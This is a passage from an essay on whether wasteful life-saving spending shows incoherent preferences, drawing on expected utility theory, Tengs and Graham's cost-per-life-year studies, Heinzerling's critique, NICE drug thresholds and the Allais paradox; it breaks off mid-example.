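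Suppose Robert counts one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds because the child has five times as many years left, seventy instead of fourteen. By the same reasoning, a child whose illness leaves only seven years counts half as much as a seventy-year-old with fourteen. If Robert objects to this, the number of years left was not his reason, or was only part of it.

He might appeal instead to the idea that everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, and that people who have not yet had one should come first. The health economist Alan Williams called such a span a "fair innings" in 1997. The sick child would still have priority. But a 75-year-old and an 85-year-old have both had their innings, so Robert can't use this reason to favour the younger patient. An auditor would need to know which reason he holds before deciding whether two of his choices conflict.

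### Risks for someone else's benefit

*At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2025) defends spending more to protect people from risks that others impose on them for profit. American agencies usually judge safety rules with a "value of a statistical life" of about $10 million. Researchers infer this figure from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

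In Waisman's example, power plants discharge polluted wastewater that gives each of 100,000 subsistence fishers a 1 in 50,000 risk of death. A regulation would halve the risk, preventing one expected death, and would cost 100,000 electricity customers $120 each, or $12 million in total. A standard cost-benefit analysis rejects the regulation because it values preventing one death at $10 million.

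Waisman objects that the fishers would then bear extra risk so that other people could have cheaper electricity. The fishers don't benefit from these plants and wouldn't have paid for the regulation. A large enough gain to everyone else might justify the extra risk, but in Waisman's view a net gain of $2 million does not. The case for the $10 million figure is stronger when the same people bear the risk and pay to reduce it, as with traces of arsenic in drinking water.

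A regulator who agrees can treat a death from an imposed risk as worse than a death from a risk that benefits the person who bears it. The regulator will then spend different amounts to save a fisher and a water drinker, and neither amount is a mistake. But suppose the regulator approves the $12 million rule for the fishers and rejects an $11 million rule that would save one person living downwind of a factory, who also gains nothing from the risk. Reversing the two decisions would save the same number of lives, of the same kind, for $1 million less. The regulator is still open to the charge of waste in this case, unless it can point to another difference that matters. Waisman prefers considered judgement to a fixed formula when moral reasons conflict, which leaves room for mistakes of this kind.

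Waisman's case also differs from Robert's in where the money goes. Robert can spend the $1 million on other patients if he turns down a transplant, but if the regulator turns down the rule, the $12 million stays with electricity customers. The opportunity cost of protecting the fishers is therefore whatever those customers would have bought. A critic who says the money could have saved more lives elsewhere has to show that somebody would have spent it that way.

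Waisman also argues that the $10 million covers only the harm of being exposed to a risk and leaves out the death itself. If so, the figure is too low for water drinkers as well as fishers, so the argument gives no reason to pay more for the fishers. The argument may also be wrong, because people presumably pay to avoid a risk of death because they might die, and adding the death separately may count the same harm twice.

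### Tossing a coin between equal claims

Suppose two patients, Ann and Ben, have equal claims to the only available liver. Robert doesn't mind which of them gets it, but he would rather toss a coin than pick one himself. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to argue against applying expected utility theory to choices made on behalf of society.

If saving Ann and saving Ben each have a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. Changing the utilities can't make the toss better than both options, because an average of two numbers can't be higher than both. Robert's preference for the coin therefore seems to violate expected utility theory, and in particular the independence axiom.

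The usual reply is that the calculation leaves out something Robert cares about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a version by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. If she values fairness, a child getting the treat through a fair toss is a different outcome from the same child getting it because she chose that child. In Robert's case, if a fair draw adds 1 to the value of either result, the toss is worth 11 and picking a patient is worth 10. Including fairness in the outcome also explains why Robert doesn't toss again when the coin favours Ann. She would already be getting the liver by a fair draw, so a second toss would add no fairness.

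The charge of waste does not apply here, since one patient lives whichever way Robert decides. It would apply if organising the draw delayed the operation and lowered the chance of success. Robert would then have to decide how much chance of survival he was willing to give up for fairness, and his choices about that could be inconsistent.

Redescribing outcomes creates a problem for expected utility theory, however. The von Neumann method measures utility using lotteries between outcomes, but a lottery between "Ann gets the liver without a draw" and "Ben gets the liver without a draw" is impossible, because the lottery would itself be a draw. If outcomes can include such facts, the theory loses a standard way of measuring utility and a popular argument that relies on it.

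### If numbers don't count

The philosopher John Taurek rejected the idea that it is better to save more people. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, to give all six an equal chance. He reasoned that nobody would suffer all five deaths. Each of the six stood to lose one life, and he saw no point of view from which five such losses add up to a greater one.

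If Taurek is right, Robert's transplant is not dominated, because moving the money to dialysis would be worse for Johnny and the gains to thirty other people would not outweigh his loss. But Taurek's view doesn't justify what Robert did, because a follower of Taurek would have tossed a coin, and Robert gave the dialysis patients no chance.

The view is also hard to represent with a utility function over who survives. Taurek would presumably rather save all five than only four of them. Yet he would toss a coin between the one and the four, and also between the one and the five. If tossing a coin meant that the two sides had equal utility, the four and the five would have equal utility too. Taurek could answer that he doesn't rank the one against the others, but then he gives up completeness.

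Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have offered an answer that considers people one at a time, as Taurek does. With one person on each side, the claims balance, and a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and we still toss the coin, her arrival hasn't changed what we do, and she can complain that we have given her life no weight. Taurek might reply that she has the same 50 percent chance of being saved as everyone else.

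An answer better suited to hospital budgets considers the choice before anyone knows who will need what. Suppose six people are equally likely to be the one who needs the whole drug. Each has a 1 in 2 chance of survival if the hospital tosses a coin, and a 5 in 6 chance if it saves the five. All six therefore have reason to prefer saving the five for their own sake, and the argument doesn't require adding one person's loss to another's. It is weaker for someone like Johnny, who already knows that he is the expensive patient, but most of a hospital's budget goes to people who don't yet know what they will need.

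### Can any behaviour be excused?

Most of these defences work by adding something to the description of outcomes. If an agent may add anything at all, no choice could ever count as a mistake. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, is the best-known recent defender of this objection, which runs as follows:

1. Expected utility theory does not restrict what an agent can care about.
2. An outcome can therefore include any detail, up to the entire history of the world and everything the agent does in it.
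3. For any history of behaviour, there is a utility function that gives that history a 1 and every other history a 0.
4. An agent with this utility function who behaves in this way is maximising expected utility.
5. So no behaviour shows, by itself, that an agent is failing to maximise expected utility.

Shah wanted to show that an AI system could maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed, and judges it technically sound but incomplete. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the argument with a creature that lies on the ground twitching, and perhaps wants exactly that series of twitches. The pizza diner can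 be defended in the same way, as someone who might have wanted to spend a penny and hold each slice in turn. Sometimes this defence is correct. Grace points out that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but may simply have wanted a trip to Paris.

The five steps are sound, but they only rule out an accusation of waste based on behaviour alone. The accusation against Robert is also based on a claim about what he wants.

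Grace replies along these lines, using the example of a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually prefers having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, however well an invented utility function fits its purchases. Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a problem to solve. She admits that it is often unclear what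 inside an agent should count as a preference.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* answers the objection by fixing in advance what has value. Its theorem concerns an agent that cares only about the final state. If the agent could also receive rewards along the way, every policy would be optimal for some set of rewards, because one could attach a large enough reward to whatever the agent did at each step, and the theorem would rule nothing out. According to the post, coherence was always about utility "over some specific stuff", not over anything at all. In Robert's case, if utility depends only on the number of survivors and rises with it, no utility function makes one transplant better than ten dialysis machines.

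We still need a reason to assume that an agent values one thing and not another. Sometimes the reason is easy to find. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of players in a world chess tournament, who we can safely assume want to win. A hospital's stated purpose is similar but weaker evidence, because hospitals have several purposes.

The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. These preferences look circular, but they are not if staying at home after turning down Rome is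 a different outcome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering. Broome allows that distinction only if it is rational to care about that kind of cowardice.

This rule allows Robert to distinguish a fair draw from a personal choice, but not a transplant approved on a Tuesday from one approved on a Wednesday. But applying it requires someone to judge which preferences are rational. The theory was supposed to provide a way to criticise Robert without telling him what to value, and Broome's limit makes it less neutral about values.

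### Asking the agent

We usually don't need a general account of rational preference to judge whether an agent's choice is wasteful, because we can judge the choice by the agent's own reasons. We can ask whether the agent, after seeing the reallocation, would endorse its original choice for a reason that it would apply elsewhere.

Robert would have to see the whole reallocation, including Johnny's death and the thirty people who would live. If he says he hadn't realised what else the money could do, he has made an error by his own standards. If he stands by the transplant, he should give his reason before anyone shows him the next case, so that he can't fit the reason to it. If he says that Johnny is a child, we can check whether children were waiting for dialysis. If he says that the hospital had promised Johnny the operation, we can check whether it keeps equally expensive promises to adults.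 If he responds to each check with a new exception, his reasons will end up describing only what he did, like the twitching creature's utility function.

Endorsement alone would be too lenient a test, because people tend to defend what they have already done. An administrator who always favoured donors' relatives, and said so, would pass even with the second condition. He could be criticised on moral grounds, but not for defeating his own aims.

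The test also requires the agent to be willing to examine the reallocation. Tetlock and colleagues' participants thought worse of Robert for deliberating, even when he then saved Johnny, so an administrator in public view has a reason to refuse. Refusing may protect his reputation, but we don't learn whether he would still choose the transplant if he knew about the thirty patients.

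## Lives and healthy years lost in real health and safety spending

Researchers who collected figures for real programmes found an even wider range of prices than Robert's list shows. The best-known collection is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. They searched published economic analyses and found estimates for 587 measures that reduce the risk of premature death for some group of people in the United States, from vaccinations and fire prevention to limits on asbestos.

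### The price of a year of life

Tengs and colleagues compared the measures by cost per life-year, meaning one year of life for one person. Preventing the death of a 45-year-old who then lives to 80 saves 35 life-years. The researchers subtracted any savings, such as avoided hospital bills, from the cost, so it can be negative. The published analyses used different methods, so the team revised the results where it could to fit common definitions. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling explains in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that the researchers also discounted future years of life by 5% a year. At that rate, a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year.

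| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per life-year.

These figures are the costs of measures that regulators could choose, and a high figure doesn't show that anyone spent the money. The most expensive measure was a control on chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per life-year. According to Heinzerling, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) never proposed it. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and no agency put any of the nine into effect. A regulator who rejects a measure at that price is acting as a cut-off price would require.

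To show waste, we have to compare a measure that somebody paid for at a high cost per life-year with one that somebody passed over at a low cost. Tengs gives examples in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The EPA limited benzene emissions from waste operations at a cost of $19 million per life-year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, considered but did not adopt a safety standard for electric power generation that would have cost $59,000 per life-year.

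In another pair of measures, companies spent $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus, at $5.4 million per life-year. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per life-year, but a fifth of them were not screened. Tengs calculates that screening the rest would cost $45,000 a year and add 192 life-years. If that money came out of the emission controls, the people those controls protect would together lose about three days of life.

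### Sixty thousand lives a year

Turning such pairs into a national total requires knowing how much the country spends on each measure. Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard centre, attempted this in a 1996 chapter, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*. They had national figures for 185 measures. For each one, they asked experts what share of the intended recipients had received it by 1992, then multiplied that share by the cost of reaching everybody. For example, sickle cell screening for all black newborns would have cost about $227,000 a year, and 80% of them received it, so they estimated spending at about $182,000.

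Heinzerling reports that Tengs and Graham then concluded that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by spending the same total in the best possible way, or save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion less.

Tengs's report for the NCPA gives the result in life-years. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years, while the best plan would have saved 1,230,000. (The possible saving of $31.1 billion is larger than the whole cost, presumably because some measures pay for themselves. Advising pregnant women to stop smoking is one, and a fifth of pregnant smokers did not receive that advice.)

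The actual spending mixed very cheap measures with very expensive ones, so its average of about $36,000 per life-year hides the waste. In the best plan, the last life-year costs about $600,000. Tengs also considers a planner who refuses to pay more than $100,000 for a life-year. This planner would spend less than the country did and still save more life-years.

In a smaller exercise, Tengs took ten measures that together cost $210 million and saved 7,645 life-years, and spent the same money according to four different rules:

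| Rule for spending the $210 million | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| Measures that reach the most people first | 8,999 |
| Measures that save the most life-years first | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost first | 8,367 |
| Measures with the lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

All four rules beat the actual spending, including the three that are wrong.

### Money that nobody was spending

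Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and Heinzerling found that the EPA had put only eleven of those into effect. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on asbestos products. The EPA never banned ten of these products, and a court overturned the ban on the other twenty-one in 1991. A planner can't save lives by moving money out of a rule that never took effect.

The error matters only if Tengs and Graham counted such rules as costing money, and it seems they did. Tengs told the Senate that the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures, so at least 59 rules that no agency ever issued must have counted as partly in effect. Tengs explained this by saying that, according to the experts, some firms had adopted the controls without a rule. Heinzerling considers this implausible for controls that cost millions of dollars per life-year, because the firm would pay the whole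 cost and the public would get most of the benefit. A firm might still give up asbestos for fear of lawsuits, but that wouldn't explain why Tengs's 1997 report listed the overturned ban as fully in effect.

Tengs answered the criticisms one by one in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002). Heinzerling complained in her *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002) that Tengs again cited expert judgement without revealing which rules the experts thought firms were following, or how widely they thought firms followed them. Without that information, nobody outside the project can correct the 60,200 figure.

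Tengs's totals limit how much the error can matter. The data include 139 government regulations, which should cover all the environmental rules, and they account for only $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion. If none of that $4.11 billion was being spent, the remaining $17.3 billion would be 81% of the total. The best plan buys the cheapest life-years first, so 81% of the money would buy at least 81% of the life-years, or about 994,000. That is still 400,000 more than the country was saving. Spending that never happened can therefore explain at most about 240,000 of the 638,000 missing life-years, if the other estimates are sound.

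Some of those estimates are unreliable, however. The list includes some measures more than once, with different analysts' figures. For arsenic controls at glass plants, one analyst estimated $2.3 million per life-year and another $51 million. Errors this large tend to exaggerate the gain from reallocation, because a planner who picks the measures with the lowest estimated costs will pick many whose costs analysts underestimated.

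Heinzerling also objects that Tengs and Graham counted only deaths that someone had quantified, which for toxic chemicals usually meant deaths from cancer. Their figures leave out lung disease, damage to the nervous system, infertility and harm to wildlife. By Heinzerling's account, Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. Heinzerling agreed but thought that environmental rules have more of them, because a helmet law, for example, does not protect rivers. For the median toxin control to be as cost-effective as the median medical measure, its uncounted benefits would have to be worth nearly 150 times the counted ones. That could be true of a rule that exists mainly to protect an ecosystem and prevents only a fraction of one cancer case, but it is harder to believe of toxin controls in general.

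The remaining dispute was about weights. Tengs argued that counting life-years is fair to old people because five more years count the same at any age. Heinzerling answered that the people who can gain only five years are mostly old or sick, so they come last under this method. Tengs defended discounting with the Keeler–Cretin paradox. If a life saved in the future counts as much as a life saved now, and money earns interest, a planner can always save more lives by waiting, and so never spends anything. Heinzerling replied that the cost of saving lives may rise too, and that spending money in thirty years can't prevent cancers caused by pollution today. She also found that discounting can raise the cost per life saved of toxin controls by several orders of magnitude.

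This part of her critique shows that the ranking of measures depends on how one weighs old against young and present against future. The case for a consistent price doesn't specify those weights. Different weights might well justify a cancer rule that compares poorly with a children's vaccine. But they couldn't explain why the country passed over a cheap measure and paid for an expensive one with the same kind of benefit for the same kind of people, so the spending looks no more consistent than before.

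Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending was "statistical murder", and cited the figure of 60,000 lives in arguing for changes to federal regulation. Tengs testified that the papers did not analyse the regulatory system, and Heinzerling similarly points out that over half of the possible gain was in medicine and only about 5% in toxin control. After the corrections, a large loss probably remains, mostly from cheap medical care that patients did not receive, but the figure of 60,200 is too uncertain to quote as a measurement.

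### New drugs in England

England is a more recent case with fewer buyers. The National Health Service (NHS) provides most health care there on a budget the government sets, and it must pay for the drugs that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half of full quality. For most of its history, NICE has generally accepted a drug if it costs less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY it adds.

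Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, studied 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. For each approved use, they took the extra cost and extra QALYs per patient over standard care, mostly from NICE documents. They estimated the number of patients by dividing sales by the standard daily dose and the usual length of treatment. About 19.8 million patients received the drugs, which cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion and produced 3.75 million QALYs.

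The researchers assumed that other NHS services produce one QALY for every £15,000. At that rate, the £75.1 billion would have produced 5 million QALYs, so the drugs caused a net loss of about 1.25 million. The losses were largest for cancer drugs, while drugs for infections produced more health than they displaced.

The drugs produced QALYs at an average of about £20,000 each. Whether they did more good than harm therefore depends on whether the NHS could have produced a QALY elsewhere for less than that:

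| Cost of a QALY elsewhere in the NHS | QALYs forgone | Net effect of the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | 5.8 million | −2.0 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.25 million |
| £20,000 | 3.75 million | about zero |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | +1.25 million |

Naci and colleagues tried many other assumptions, such as longer treatments and cheaper generic versions. Apart from the £30,000 figure, the only one that gave a positive result was that doctors would use each drug solely for the condition in which it offered the best value.

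### How economists estimate the health forgone

Economists use differences between local health services to estimate how much life patients lose when the NHS buys new drugs, because hospitals can't record which patients would have lived longer if it had bought fewer. They compare what each area spends on a disease with how many people there die of it, adjusting for the tendency of areas with sicker people to get more money. From this they estimate how many deaths a little more spending prevents. They then convert the deaths into years of life, adjust for quality of life, and add an allowance for benefits that don't show up in death rates.

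In 2015 a team that included the economist Karl Claxton used such data to produce an estimate of £12,936 per QALY. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies using different methods also produced estimates well below £20,000. NICE's founders based its range on their own judgement, before any such estimates existed.

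The drug industry rejects the £15,000 figure. Jordan, in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, argues for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry that the mortality data are incomplete and sometimes poor, and that researchers have found plausible assumptions that put the figure within NICE's range. She also doubts that managers usually cut existing services to pay for new drugs. This is her strongest objection, because the method infers losses from past differences between areas and doesn't trace the money from a particular drug to a particular clinic. But the budget is fixed, so if managers don't cut existing services, they must put off something new.

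Jordan's other points carry less weight. She notes that £15,000 is in 2016 prices and comes to £19,085 in late-2024 prices. With that figure, the net loss would fall below 200,000 QALYs. However, Naci and colleagues counted the cost of the drugs in the prices of the time, so using a 2024 figure makes the drugs look better than they were. She also notes that drug companies paid £6.5 billion back to the NHS between 2019 and 2023. Much of that came after the study period, but subtracting all of it from the cost of the drugs would still leave a loss of about 800,000 QALYs.

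Jordan contrasts the £15,000 with the £70,000 at which the Treasury's guidance values a QALY. The £70,000 is what a QALY is worth to society, while the £15,000 is what it costs the NHS to produce one. If both figures are right, the government has a good reason to give the NHS more money, but the NHS still has no reason to pay £30,000 from its existing budget for a QALY it could produce for £15,000.

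A fairer complaint is that the study includes many drugs' expensive years and leaves out the cheaper ones that may follow. More than half of the NICE decisions in the study date from 2015 or later, and companies charge high prices until their patents run out. By 2020, only 35 of the 183 drugs had cheaper copies.

### The higher threshold of 2026

In December 2025 the British government announced that NICE's range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY from April 2026. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, NICE had not formally raised the range since NICE was founded in 1999. The rise was part of an agreement that exempted British medicines from American tariffs. NICE (2025) expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses a year as a result, on top of about 70.

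At £15,000 per QALY, a drug at the old upper limit displaces two QALYs for each one it adds, and a drug at the new limit displaces about 2.3. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues warn that companies will also be able to charge up to the new limit for drugs that NICE would have recommended anyway. If a company charges £35,000 per QALY for a drug it would otherwise have sold at £30,000, the extra £5,000 buys no additional health and displaces a third of a QALY.

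Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite a calculation that each extra £1 billion a year spent on new medicines would lead to about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. That is about £8,300 per QALY, well below the £13,000 they give elsewhere in the same editorial. At £13,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs.

*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026), published in the medical journal BMJ, gives a much larger estimate. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, BMJ Group (2026), the deal will cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by 2036. If the government doesn't provide extra money, the summary says, this will cause 229,000 deaths, or 291,000 with the effects on social care. The estimate covers the whole deal, which also lowers the rebates that companies pay and commits the government to doubling the share of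 national income spent on new medicines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the higher threshold.

The estimate of 229,000 deaths is also a gross figure. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) objects that Cross and colleagues gave no value to the health that the extra medicines would produce, or to drugs that companies might now launch in Britain earlier, or at all. The critique then applies the same method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. It presents this as a reason to distrust the method, but pay rises do take money from other services, and the result looks absurd mainly because the calculation leaves out what they bought, such as an end to strikes. Estimating the deal's net effect on health would mean subtracting the benefits of the new medicines, which could be small if most of the money goes on higher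 prices for drugs patients would have received anyway.

### Whether a country counts as one agent

Robert has one budget, but the Harvard figures combine spending by agencies, companies, hospitals and patients, and Tengs did not separate public money from private. Phosphorus companies, for example, pay for their own emission controls. If the EPA had dropped the rule, the companies would have kept the money, as Waisman's electricity customers would have, and no official could have sent it to a clinic that screens newborns. Each party might have used its own consistent price for a year of life while the country as a whole lost hundreds of thousands of life-years.

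The loss shrinks as one moves towards bodies that resemble a single agent:

| Who would reallocate the money | Possible gain in life-years per year |
|---|---|
| Somebody in control of all 185 measures | about 638,000 |
| Somebody in control of the 139 regulations | 117,000 |
| The EPA, among its own rules | under 13,000 |

The last row follows from Heinzerling's finding that reallocating spending within the EPA would yield less than 2% of the total gain. Most of the waste therefore comes from differences between decision-makers, which provide little evidence about whether any one of them has incoherent preferences.

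Someone might answer that Congress stands above all of them, and could repeal a costly rule, tax the companies and pay for the screening. That is true, and it gives members of Congress a reason to look at figures like these. But a legislature can have circular preferences even if each of its members is perfectly consistent. Suppose three legislators rank clean air, road safety and hospitals as follows:

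- The first prefers clean air to road safety, and road safety to hospitals.
- The second prefers road safety to hospitals, and hospitals to clean air.
- The third prefers hospitals to clean air, and clean air to road safety.

Two of the three would vote for clean air over road safety, two for road safety over hospitals, and two for hospitals over clean air. The majority's preferences form a circle, like the pizza diner's, but no single voter has circular preferences.

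Heinzerling adds that if the whole country does count as one agent, there is no reason to consider only programmes that save lives. By the same logic, Tengs and Graham should move money out of bombers, tobacco subsidies, leaf blowers and cable television before changing any safety rule. Tengs defended the narrower scope as more scientific, and it did make the study manageable. But a country that buys leaf blowers when it could buy nicotine patches clearly wants other things besides years of life. Figures on life-years can measure how far its spending falls short of one aim, but they can't establish that its preferences are inconsistent, since people may have moral reasons for paying unequal prices or may simply value other goods.

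The NHS comes much closer to Robert's position. One government sets its budget, and money moves from other services to new drugs whether or not anybody compares the two. Naci and colleagues describe "incoherence in NICE's approach", because NICE commits itself to considering the patients who lose out and then uses a threshold that doesn't reflect what they lose. This criticism rests on NICE's own stated aim as well as on spending figures.

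NICE could reply that some patients' QALYs deserve more weight. From 2009 it accepted prices of up to about £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extend life near its end. In 2010 it recommended trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY. At £15,000 per QALY displaced, other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for each one gained. Giving dying patients' QALYs three times the weight would justify this, but, as in Culyer's example, NICE would have to give the same weight to any dying patients who lost out. It couldn't identify them, because it judges the drugs while managers elsewhere decide what to cut.

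The 2026 threshold raises a different difficulty, because the government no longer presents it as a way to get the most health from the budget. NICE's chief executive described the new range as support for the life sciences sector and the wider economy. A government that values investment and exports as well as health can accept some loss of QALYs without contradicting itself. It would still be wasting lives if it could have secured the same investment while losing less health, such as by paying companies directly to build laboratories. AstraZeneca announced £300 million of investment in England after the deal and credited the new pricing, but the deal will cost the NHS £1.3 billion in 2028 alone. Outsiders would need the government's forecast of what the deal will bring in and what it will displace to judge whether there was a less harmful way to secure the investment. BMJ Group's *The UK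 government must publish a detailed impact assessment* calls for that forecast. By July 2026 the health department had assessed the wider costs but had not published the assessment.

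## Uncertain rescues and the case for weighting by probability

The QALY figures for new drugs in England are averages. A drug that adds half a QALY per patient might give two extra years to one patient in four and nothing to the rest, but across millions of patients luck hardly affects the total. It can matter much more in a single large rescue. Suppose Robert can spend $1 million on a programme that is certain to save 100 people, or on one that has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The second saves 450 people on average, at about $2,200 per expected life, compared with $10,000 for the first.

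The proof about prices covers only known results, so it doesn't show that Robert wastes anything by choosing the first programme. The second programme saves fewer people one time in ten, so neither option dominates the other.

The theorem about kinds of life helps a little. Robert can treat lives saved if the second programme works and lives saved if it fails as two kinds of life. If he can divide his money between the programmes, any undominated plan then fits some pair of weights on the two events. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. By choosing the certain 100, Robert acts as if success had a weight of less than a fifth, although he knows its probability is 90%. Expected utility theory is stricter because it requires him to use the probabilities themselves as weights in every choice.

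### Weights that add up to one

The person who gave a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails was willing to swap an apple for a guaranteed 0.8 apples. Because the weights add up to 1.3, this person will prefer any guaranteed payment above 1/1.3, or about 0.77 apples, to a whole apple. Weights that add up to less than 1 cause the opposite mistake. In another example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone's weights on heads, tails and anything else add up to 0.9. If we offer this person a guaranteed 1.1 apples for one apple, they value the offer at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and turn down a free tenth of an apple.

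The Dutch book argument applies to both mistakes. Suppose a bookmaker sets one price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and another for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and will buy or sell either ticket at its price. If the prices are 60 and 70 cents, a customer can sell the bookmaker one of each for $1.30 and pay out $1 however the coin lands. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, the customer can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1. The bookmaker avoids a certain loss only if the prices add up to exactly $1.

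Yudkowsky uses the same method to show how the probabilities of successive events must combine. Suppose the bookmaker sells three tickets:

- The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the road to a hospital is open.
- The second costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the ambulance arrives in time. If the road is closed, the bet is off and the price is refunded.
- The third costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the road is open and the ambulance arrives in time.

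The third ticket is too cheap because its price is below the product of the other two prices, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A customer who sells the bookmaker ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third makes $4 if the road is closed and $1 if it is open, whether or not the ambulance is late. The bookmaker must price the third ticket at 0.42 to avoid this loss.

Yudkowsky concedes that no sensible bookmaker would buy and sell at the same price, partly because some customers know more than the bookmaker does. He treats these bets as shorthand for arguments like the one about apples, which assume only that people prefer more apples to fewer.

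Both kinds of argument also assume that people value a gamble by multiplying each result by a weight and summing the products. Robert could have flawless probabilities and still choose between rescues differently, such as by giving extra importance to certainty.

### Four hundred people for certain

In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky describes a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. He reports that most people choose the 400, and calls this foolish because the gamble saves 450 on average. He then restates the same options in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. Most people choose the gamble this time.

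Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a reversal of this kind in a 1981 experiment about a disease that threatened 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options to another group in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

If exactly 500 people are in danger, Yudkowsky's two descriptions have the same results, so anyone who answers them differently is letting the wording decide who lives. (The first description doesn't say how many people are in danger, so some readers may imagine a different situation.)

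Choosing the 400 under both descriptions is coherent, however, as long as the last 100 lives are worth less than a ninth as much as the first 400, or about as much as 44 of them. Yudkowsky rules this out by assuming that an extra life is worth the same however many others are saved. That is plausible when the people are strangers to one another. If they were the last 500 speakers of a language, Robert might reasonably care more about making sure that most of them survive than about saving them all.

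### Two choices that no utilities fit

The French economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that a taste for certainty can also produce choices that no utilities fit. Yudkowsky simplifies the example and uses prizes of $1 million and $5 million, but it works equally well with lives:

| Choice | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 people saved for certain | 90% chance of saving 500 |
| Second | 50% chance of saving 100 | 45% chance of saving 500 |

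If a gamble fails, nobody is saved. Robert might choose plan A the first time, because he doesn't want to risk saving nobody when he could certainly have saved 100. The second time he might choose plan B, because 45% is nearly as good as 50% and plan B could save five times as many people.

Let saving nobody have a utility of 0, saving 100 people a utility of a, and saving 500 a utility of b. Robert's first choice requires a to be greater than 0.9b. His second requires 0.45b to be greater than 0.5a, which means 0.9b must be greater than a. No values of a and b meet both conditions.

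Robert can't explain the pattern by saying that each extra life matters less to him. He should choose plan A both times if the other 400 people together count for less than about 11 of the first 100, and plan B both times if they count for more.

The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss. Half the time nobody can be saved, and the other half Robert's plan goes ahead. This is why the independence axiom rules out the pattern. It requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when we mix each, at the same odds, with the same third gamble. Here, the third gamble is that nobody is saved.

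### Paying two lives to stay put

Suppose a storm has a 50% chance of closing the only road overnight. If the road closes, nobody can be saved. If it stays open, a rescue team will follow Robert's orders, which are currently for plan A. He can change the orders at any time, but each change takes a nurse away from another ward, where one patient will die as a result.

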